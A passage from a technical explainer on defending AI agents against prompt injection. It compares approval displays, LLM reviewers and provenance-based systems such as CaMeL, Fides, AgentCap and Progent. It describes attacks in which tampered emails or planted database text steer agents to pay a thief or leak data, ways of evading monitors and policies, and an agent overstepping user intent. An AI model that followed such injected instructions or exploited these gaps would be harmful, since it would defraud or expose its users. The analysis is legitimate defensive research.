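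Like such a token, the code doesn't help if the proposal already contains the thief's account number when it reaches the accountant. She would have to notice that the number isn't A's, and few people memorize their suppliers' account numbers. A more useful display would compare the number with the supplier records and warn her that they differ.

Batches of payments weaken the protection further. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. On that wording, moving 1,000 euros from A's payment to B's would change neither, so the company should also tie the code to each payee's amount. According to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer should be able to check the list of payees if they wish, so an accountant could approve 60 payments without reading it.

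### Understanding the consequences

An accurate display of a proposed action may still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. Injected instructions lead it to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that it contains rows the agent isn't allowed to send.

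Hossain and colleagues tested four approval displays on 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
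| The same information, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain. After adjustment, rearranging it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the last two displays.

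With the best display, volunteers still approved almost one harmful request in four. Half of the requests were harmful, so an accountant who sees one forged invoice a year would probably be less alert. At the median speeds in the table, 100 decisions would take her 27 minutes with a short description and 55 minutes with the consequences.

### How often people approve

Published figures suggest that people rarely refuse an agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

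Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one approval prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

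Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a higher rate of refusal in a simulated day of work. When prompted to decide on actions as they arose, participants approved 96 of the 238 that went too far (40.3 per cent). Together with the other two experiments, this suggests that reviewers' accuracy varies greatly with the task and the display, but that none of these groups came close to stopping every harmful action.

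Some users avoid approval decisions. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". That approval lets an agent do almost anything, because Python is a general-purpose programming language.

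### When proposals increase faster than reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025. By April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

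Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share receiving any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share receiving an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while humans continued to approve about half of pull requests without a written comment.

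Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because developers would probably have had to reverse more changes if reviewers had started approving many obviously broken ones.

The flat rates don't show that review remained as good at finding faults. The merge rate measures the reviewers' own decisions, so it would stay high if they approved everything. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and they may repair the fault with a new change instead. Neither rate captures undetected defects, service failures or code that has become harder to maintain, as He and colleagues note. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output rose faster.

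The rates are even less useful as evidence about attacks. One malicious change among 10,000 pull requests would raise the reversal rate by 0.01 percentage points, and only if someone found it, which an attacker would try to prevent.

The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, so others may see smaller changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for most of it.

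### Asking for fewer decisions

One remedy is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because of its design rather than any danger. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, just as a good result in GitHub's preview mode doesn't count as approval of a later run.

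To reduce the number of approval requests, the agent can also work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would affect something outside it. If too many routine actions still need review, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them. Similarly, the invoice company could automatically pay any invoice that matches an order and the supplier's recorded account, and the accountant would review only the exceptions.

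This makes the rules more important, and users may not write good ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group wrote four rules before the simulated day began. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on actions as they arose. The company should probably test its payment rules on past invoices before relying on them.

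*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. A program always blocks the most dangerous actions and allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. If the categories are too coarse, the program will block safe actions, but very fine categories are hard to maintain.

The invoice agent could save a draft email without approval, but a payment to a new account would need it, because the company may never recover the money. The classification also has to consider what an action makes possible, as well as whether it can be undone. Changing a supplier's contact address is easy to reverse, for example, but by then a thief may already have used the new address to "confirm" false bank details.

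For the most sensitive decisions, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring authentication instead of a yes-or-no answer. A fingerprint or a code from a separate device would be harder for a steered agent to supply than a click in its own chat window. Authentication might also interrupt the habit of clicking "yes" if the requests are rare.

### Two reviewers or a delay

Requiring two people to approve a payment would add only limited protection. If each independently caught dangerous requests at the 13.6 per cent rate of Anthropic's testers, together they would catch about 25 per cent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because they would see the same display and each might rely on the other to read it carefully. A second approval also doubles the work, which could make both people less attentive.

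A second reviewer is more useful if they know something the first doesn't. For example, the warehouse manager may know that supplier B never delivered the goods listed on an invoice, which the accountant couldn't tell from the payment request.

Delayed execution gives new information time to arrive. If the company holds payments to new accounts for two days, supplier A may report that someone has broken into its mailbox. The executor must check the current records again before it pays. Most invoices can wait two days, but a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour can't work with such a delay.

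Holding payments longer doesn't give the accountant more time to review them. If 60 payments arrive each day and she can examine only 40 properly, the backlog grows by 20 a day, however long the company holds each one. She will eventually have to hurry, hire help or let some through unexamined.

### A language model as the reviewer

Since August 2026, "auto mode" has been the default in Anthropic's Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second language model reviews actions that might be risky, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for another approach. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, at the sandbox boundary.

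In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 943. The model did worse on 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The model often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented.

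Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested the reviewers against 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent with the Codex reviewer, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

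A model doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's reviewer model blocked commands at the same rate throughout a session. But, as with GitHub's detection agent, an attacker can try to manipulate it through the text it reads. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the reviewer, which sees only the user's messages and the calls themselves. An attacker can still influence the reviewer through a call's arguments, such as the text of an email or the reference line of a payment.

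Hiding the tool results from the reviewer also removes evidence. Suppose the accountant tells the agent to pay this week's invoices, and the agent requests a payment to an account she never mentioned. The reviewer can't tell whether the account number came from the supplier records or from the tampered email. Showing it the email would reveal the source but could also let the attacker address the reviewer directly. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of information and accepts it in return for better resistance to injection.

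Models, like people, judge proposals better when they see an accurate display. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested 15 language models as approvers. They caught 30 per cent of attacks at first, and 98 per cent once the gateway supplied a display built from the action. With that display, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

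Anthropic doesn't consider its reviewer a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes changes. For the invoice company, a change of bank details is one of these. The accountant, unlike either model, can phone supplier A on the number already in the company's records and ask whether the new account is genuine, without relying on anything in the email.

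## How much do checks on a proposal's arguments and sources help?

Reviewers often can't tell where the values in a proposal came from, but a program can track this. Provenance tracking labels each value with its source, keeps that label as the agent uses the value, and rejects a sensitive argument if only untrusted text supports it. In published tests, such checks stop most attacks that try to make an agent misuse a tool. They also block some legitimate work, and they can't verify that a new supplier's account number is genuine.

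### Labels on values

Provenance tracking is part of information-flow control, a branch of computer security concerned with where data come from and where they may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for combining labels. Its integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and a value computed from several others is trusted only if all of them are. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a value. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a contract, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read an invoice, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

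Suppose the accountant asks the invoice agent to pay supplier A's latest invoice, and the agent reads the tampered email. Its proposal then contains these values:

| Value | Source | Label | Company's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Accountant's request | Trusted | Must be trusted |
| Thief's account number | Email | Untrusted | Must be trusted, so the check refuses |
| 4,200 euros | Email | Untrusted | May be untrusted, up to 5,000 euros |
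| Invoice 317 | Email | Untrusted | May be untrusted |

The company can't require a trusted source for every argument, because that would block any payment whose amount appears only on the invoice. Someone has to decide which arguments are sensitive enough to need one, and a steered agent can still inflate the amount.

The genuine email contains A's real account number, which is also untrusted text. AgentCap, Suresh and Gao's system that issues a token for each approved call, handles this by recording the values each source has supplied and rejecting a protected argument only if no trusted source contains it. The payment to A's real number passes because that number is also in the supplier records, while a payment to the thief's number fails because it appears only in the email.

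This comparison doesn't show why the model chose a value. Supplier B's account number is also in the records, so if an email persuades the agent to use it for A's invoice, the proposal could still pass the provenance check. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a checker with access only to a tool's inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. To trace a value through every step, the system has to control the computation itself.

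### CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models, one that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

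CaMeL works in four steps, according to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it asks a quarantined model, which has no tools.
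4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments, and on the values they depend on, against a security policy.

CaMeL's researchers call these labels "capabilities", but they record a value's source and permitted readers and don't grant access to anything.

For supplier A's invoice, the program might fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount, look up A's account number in the supplier records and request the payment. The tampered email can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the email was opened. It can only affect which existing branch runs and what the quarantined model extracts, such as 4,900 euros instead of 4,200.

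A fixed plan isn't enough by itself. If the planning model writes a program that takes the account number from the email, the thief can get paid without changing the plan, so the label check has to catch this.

Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's original results on the 97 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL required the models to read about 2.8 times as much text and write about 2.7 times as much.

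CaMeL's researchers also demonstrated two ways for information to leak despite the labels, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers. If a program stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who observes the error learns something about the secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a more restricted language, partly because Python's error handling makes information flow hard to analyse.

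### What later tests of CaMeL found

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents can be insecure together even if each uses CaMeL. In their test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' data from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages.

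The third agent treated that whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The first two agents had kept to their plans. The failure occurred because the database text lost its provenance label when it passed from one agent to another.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The gap between agents therefore mattered little in these attacks, though an attacker who knows about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

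Other tests suggest that CaMeL's larger problem is how much legitimate work it blocks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases because none of the original AgentDojo cases it selected worked on a recent model. On the new cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent but completed only 27.5 per cent of tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, allowed 7.5 per cent of attacks and completed 90 per cent of tasks. These percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases, where 2.5 per cent would be one attack, so the difference in tasks completed is much better established than the difference in security.

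CaMeL does worst when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. *DRIFT* (2025) identified six such tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none. The paper's own system, also called DRIFT, completed 17.8 per cent. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change as the agent works. With GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks under every defence than it did undefended. Attacks rarely succeeded against most of the defences, because those defences blocked legitimate actions along with malicious ones.

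CaMeL may also be hard to transfer to coding agents. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted it for an agent that writes operating system commands and found no measurable improvement in security, though the researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptation. One likely difficulty is that a command is free text and can do several things at once, whereas a payment request has a separate field for each argument.

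### How Fides differs

In Fides, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planning model chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one, as in an ordinary agent. To keep the conversation trusted, Fides replaces each untrusted value with a placeholder. For example, the planning model might receive an email's date but only a placeholder for its text.

The planning model can pass a placeholder to a tool without reading the text it stands for, or have a quarantined model answer a question about that text. It can also read the text itself, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later consequential action, such as a payment. A second policy lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

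Fides can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. Because the answer carries only one bit, the company can allow consequential actions based on it while still refusing actions based on free text.

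Limiting the number of bits in an answer restricts what an attacker can communicate, but it doesn't limit the harm the answer can do. If the question is whether the finance director has approved a payment, a false "yes" may be enough for a theft. In the calendar example, the quarantined model also extracts the event details from the email, so the sender can still choose the time and the guests.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against Fides with its policies switched on. The next table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

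| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers report that Fides completes 8 per cent more tasks than the ordinary agent, but this compares only the last two rows. Across the four settings, Fides completes an average of 50.0 per cent of tasks, against 84.3 per cent for the ordinary agent without checks. A company that switched from an unprotected agent to Fides would therefore see its completion rate fall by about 34 percentage points. Much of this loss comes from GPT-4o's poor use of placeholders. With OpenAI's o1 and the policies switched off, Fides was only 6.3 per cent behind the ordinary agent.

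Fides fails some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so Fides blocks the transaction. An invoice agent routinely does something similar, so it could work under Fides only if trusted software supplied the payee and the policy allowed the amount to come from untrusted text.

### AgentCap's results

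Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a benchmark whose attacks are meant to cause direct harm or steal data.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
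| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

When agents were under attack, AgentCap barely changed the share of users' own tasks they completed on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, the share fell from 74.10 to 62.24 per cent with GPT-4o and from 72.96 to 65.37 per cent with GPT-5.4.

The falls in the last column amount to very few tasks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks without an attack, so 3.1 points is three tasks and 7.2 points is seven. Suresh and Gao made 51 such cases for InjecAgent, where the falls are six and three cases. They ran each test only once, so these figures give a rough idea of how much performance drops without an attack, but not of which model's drops more. The reductions in attack success are far too large to be due to chance in a single run.

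The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fall into three groups:

- Some aimed only to change the agent's text, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.
- Some changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. If the company protects the account number but not the amount, the email can raise a payment from 4,200 to 4,900 euros.
- Some changed a protected argument through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Suppose suppliers can edit a "remarks" field in the company's records, and the policy treats the whole record as trusted. A thief with access to A's login could put an account number there.

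Suresh and Gao describe the last two groups as gaps in the policy, not failures to enforce it. The distinction matters to whoever repairs the system, but the company loses the same amount of money in both cases.

Those gaps were presumably still there when GPT-5.4 was tested, because Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each AgentDojo setting and froze it before the tests. GPT-5.4 probably resisted the attacks that could have exploited the gaps. A different attack, or an attack on a cheaper model, might still exploit them.

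### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, without tracking where the values came from. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. For example, if the user wants a summary sent to their own Slack account, the first rules might allow messages to anyone. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model would propose allowing messages only to that account.

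A logical reasoning program called an SMT solver then checks whether the new rules permit anything the old rules did not. Progent automatically applies changes that add no permissions, but any other change needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker manipulates the model that drafts the rules.

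Even with this guarantee, the remaining permissions can be wrong. Suppose the first rules let the invoice agent pay any account, because the accountant's request didn't include an account number. The drafting model reads the tampered email and proposes allowing payments only to the account named there. That change adds no permissions, so Progent would apply it automatically, and the rules would then allow the theft and forbid the genuine payment. To prevent this, an approver would have had to notice that the first rule was too broad.

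On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even when set to approve every request for more permissions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each added permission. About 6 per cent of rule changes added permissions, so a reviewer would have had fairly few to consider. Like AgentCap, Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that affect only the agent's text.

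Suresh and Gao ran Progent themselves and found that AgentCap allowed fewer attacks and more legitimate work. With GPT-4o and no attack, AgentCap completed 78.35 per cent of tasks and Progent completed 68.04 per cent. Under attack, they completed 74.88 and 59.64 per cent. Suresh and Gao say Progent completed fewer tasks because its drafted rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted.

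Part of that gap may exist because people wrote AgentCap's policies and a model wrote Progent's. *Bounded Agents* compared its own system with a version of Progent that used handwritten rules. No attack succeeded against either system, and Progent's task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on average. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the systems as equivalent if they differed by no more than two points.

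### A model that drafts the grants

Writing rules by hand is practical for an agent that only pays invoices, but not for an assistant that gets a different task every hour. IntentCap, a prototype from September 2026, has a language model draft a short-lived grant for each task and then uses ordinary code to check the draft. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, specify which source may supply each part of the grant:

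| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, selected files, permitted destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The form of the call and the extent of the credentials |
| Tool results, files and other data | Observed values, such as the contents of a table |

In the researchers' example, a user selects two PDF files and asks the agent to extract their tables and open an issue in a named code repository. Hidden text in one file names a different repository. If the drafting model puts that name into the grant, the checker rejects the grant because the name isn't in the user's request. A list of banned websites wouldn't catch this, because the attacker's repository can be on the same legitimate site as the one the user named.

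This also handles the case that AgentCap's comparison could miss. Each value must come from the right source for its field, so a repository name that appears in a trusted tool description still can't become the destination.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 per cent. This is good evidence that most of the checker's protection comes from separating the sources. But a replay tests the checker on recorded events, without a live agent that might respond differently. Zheng and colleagues leave full attack tests, and attacks that target the labels or the drafting model, to future work.

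If the checker is sound, a manipulated drafting model can't give the agent more authority than the user did. It can still draft a bad grant within those limits, such as one that selects supplier B when the user authorised both A and B. It can also leave out a permission the task needs, which would stop the work. The outcome then depends on how precisely the user states the task. If the accountant asks the agent to "pay this week's invoices", she names no supplier, so the company would have to either refuse the payment or treat her words as permission to pay every approved supplier. The second option leaves the choice to the model again.

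IntentCap's fixed division of sources also creates a practical problem, because it labels every tool result as observed data, which can't supply a destination. If the agent looks up supplier A's account number with a tool, the number counts as observed data even though it comes from the company's own records. The accountant could instead select supplier A in a form, and the executor could look up the number outside the agent's reach.

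Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate avoids these questions by forbidding any model to draft or change the policy. That is probably the better choice for the invoice company, since its rules rarely change. A general assistant may need a model to draft its grants to be usable, and a checker that limits those grants to the user's request is much safer than one that lets the drafting model add permissions based on an email.

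### Who wrote the policies, and who chose the attacks?

The published results depend on good policies. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, then froze them before testing. Freezing them prevented adjustments for particular attacks, but Suresh and Gao still knew in advance what the users would ask for. A company has to write policies for requests it hasn't seen, and would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

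Costa and colleagues had even more help with their labels, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. They chose this rule to get a clear baseline. It tests whether Fides enforces labels correctly, but not whether a company would label the right fields. Labeling mistakes of that kind caused AgentCap's third group of remaining attacks. Narisetty and colleagues add that people can paste untrusted text into their own requests, which most systems label as trusted.

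Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against Fides with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues reduced the count to zero after reading the cases. Across the systems they tested, they discounted results in which a policy had blocked the tool, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed only some text. Those exclusions are reasonable for a test of tool misuse, but they mean that a count of zero doesn't rule out an agent giving its user a false account of an invoice.

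A further weakness is that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. They existed before most of these defences, so they don't show what an attacker could do after studying one. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve earlier defences that trained models to resist injections or tried to detect them. Most had reported almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

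The same researchers, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, then tested Progent with an attack adapted to it. The attack targeted the model that updates Progent's rules, the only part of the system that an email could influence. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the results are averages of three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
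| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Users' tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging. Progent's own researchers had found similar success rates, about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent, when they attacked its updates. But Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes also made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. Their study has not been peer reviewed, and it did not test the attack that matters most for a propose-only agent, one that uses only actions the rules already allow. An example is an inflated invoice from an approved supplier.

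Progent's drawbacks were easier to see. Task completion fell by about 18 points, and the agent needed about 15 times as many language-model calls per task.

Some recent models resist the old attacks on their own, which makes those attacks less useful for testing a defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran 20 AgentDojo banking cases on each of two current models, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of using a fixed list. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the filter PIGuard, the fixed attacks never succeeded, but the generated ones did in 8.2 per cent of cases. This shows that a defence can appear perfect because the attacks used to test it are old. PIGuard doesn't check arguments, so the result doesn't show that AgentCap or Fides would fail too.

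### Deciding to trust a new account number

Even with better policies and tests, the company would still have a problem when it approves supplier C, because C's account number isn't in its records and arrives in an email. A rule that refuses every account number supported only by untrusted text will refuse this one, whether C or a thief sent it.

In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced task completion in runs without an attack from 100 to 80 per cent. The models had already resisted every attack in that test, so the list brought no measured benefit. A stronger attack might succeed, so this result doesn't justify removing the list, but the company needs some way to add payees.

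Tasks that leave more to the agent are also easier to attack. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user had left open. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases when the user left the choice of action open and in 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. An agent that follows any instructions in a file or an email lets the sender influence what it does, and no label can prevent that without also changing the task.

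Someone therefore has to decide to change the value's label from untrusted to trusted, which is called endorsement in information-flow control. The company could do this once for each supplier. After an accountant confirms C's account number and enters it in the supplier records, later payments can use it without another endorsement. The accountant should endorse only the number, because endorsing the whole email would also mark any instructions in it as trusted.

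Software can make some endorsements. A company could let Fides act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, or trust a document after a filter finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantees. A filter would be especially poor protection against a forged invoice, which may contain a wrong account number but no injected instruction.

The corresponding decision for private data is declassification, which means deliberately releasing it to someone the label would otherwise exclude. Declassification is robust if an attacker can't influence that decision. Suppose the accountant tells the agent to send A's payment history to a new auditor. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, the system can reasonably treat the release as what she intended. But if the agent proposes the same message after reading an email from a stranger, the system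 should refuse, because the stranger may have caused the proposal.

Costa and colleagues obtain a form of robust declassification by enforcing only the first of their two policies. The agent may then send private data to someone not on the list of permitted readers, but only while its conversation contains no untrusted text. Enforcing both policies is safer but blocks releases the user intended.

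Endorsement must also be independent of the attacker. Asking the user to confirm the value, as CaMeL does for some tasks, brings back the problems of human approval. Narisetty and colleagues note that attackers can target the user's decision too, and they know of no general account of which tasks of this kind an agent can perform securely. The accountant can phone supplier C, but the company has no number on record, so she needs one from a source other than the email, such as a signed contract. Otherwise a thief could confirm the account, and the system would label it as trusted.
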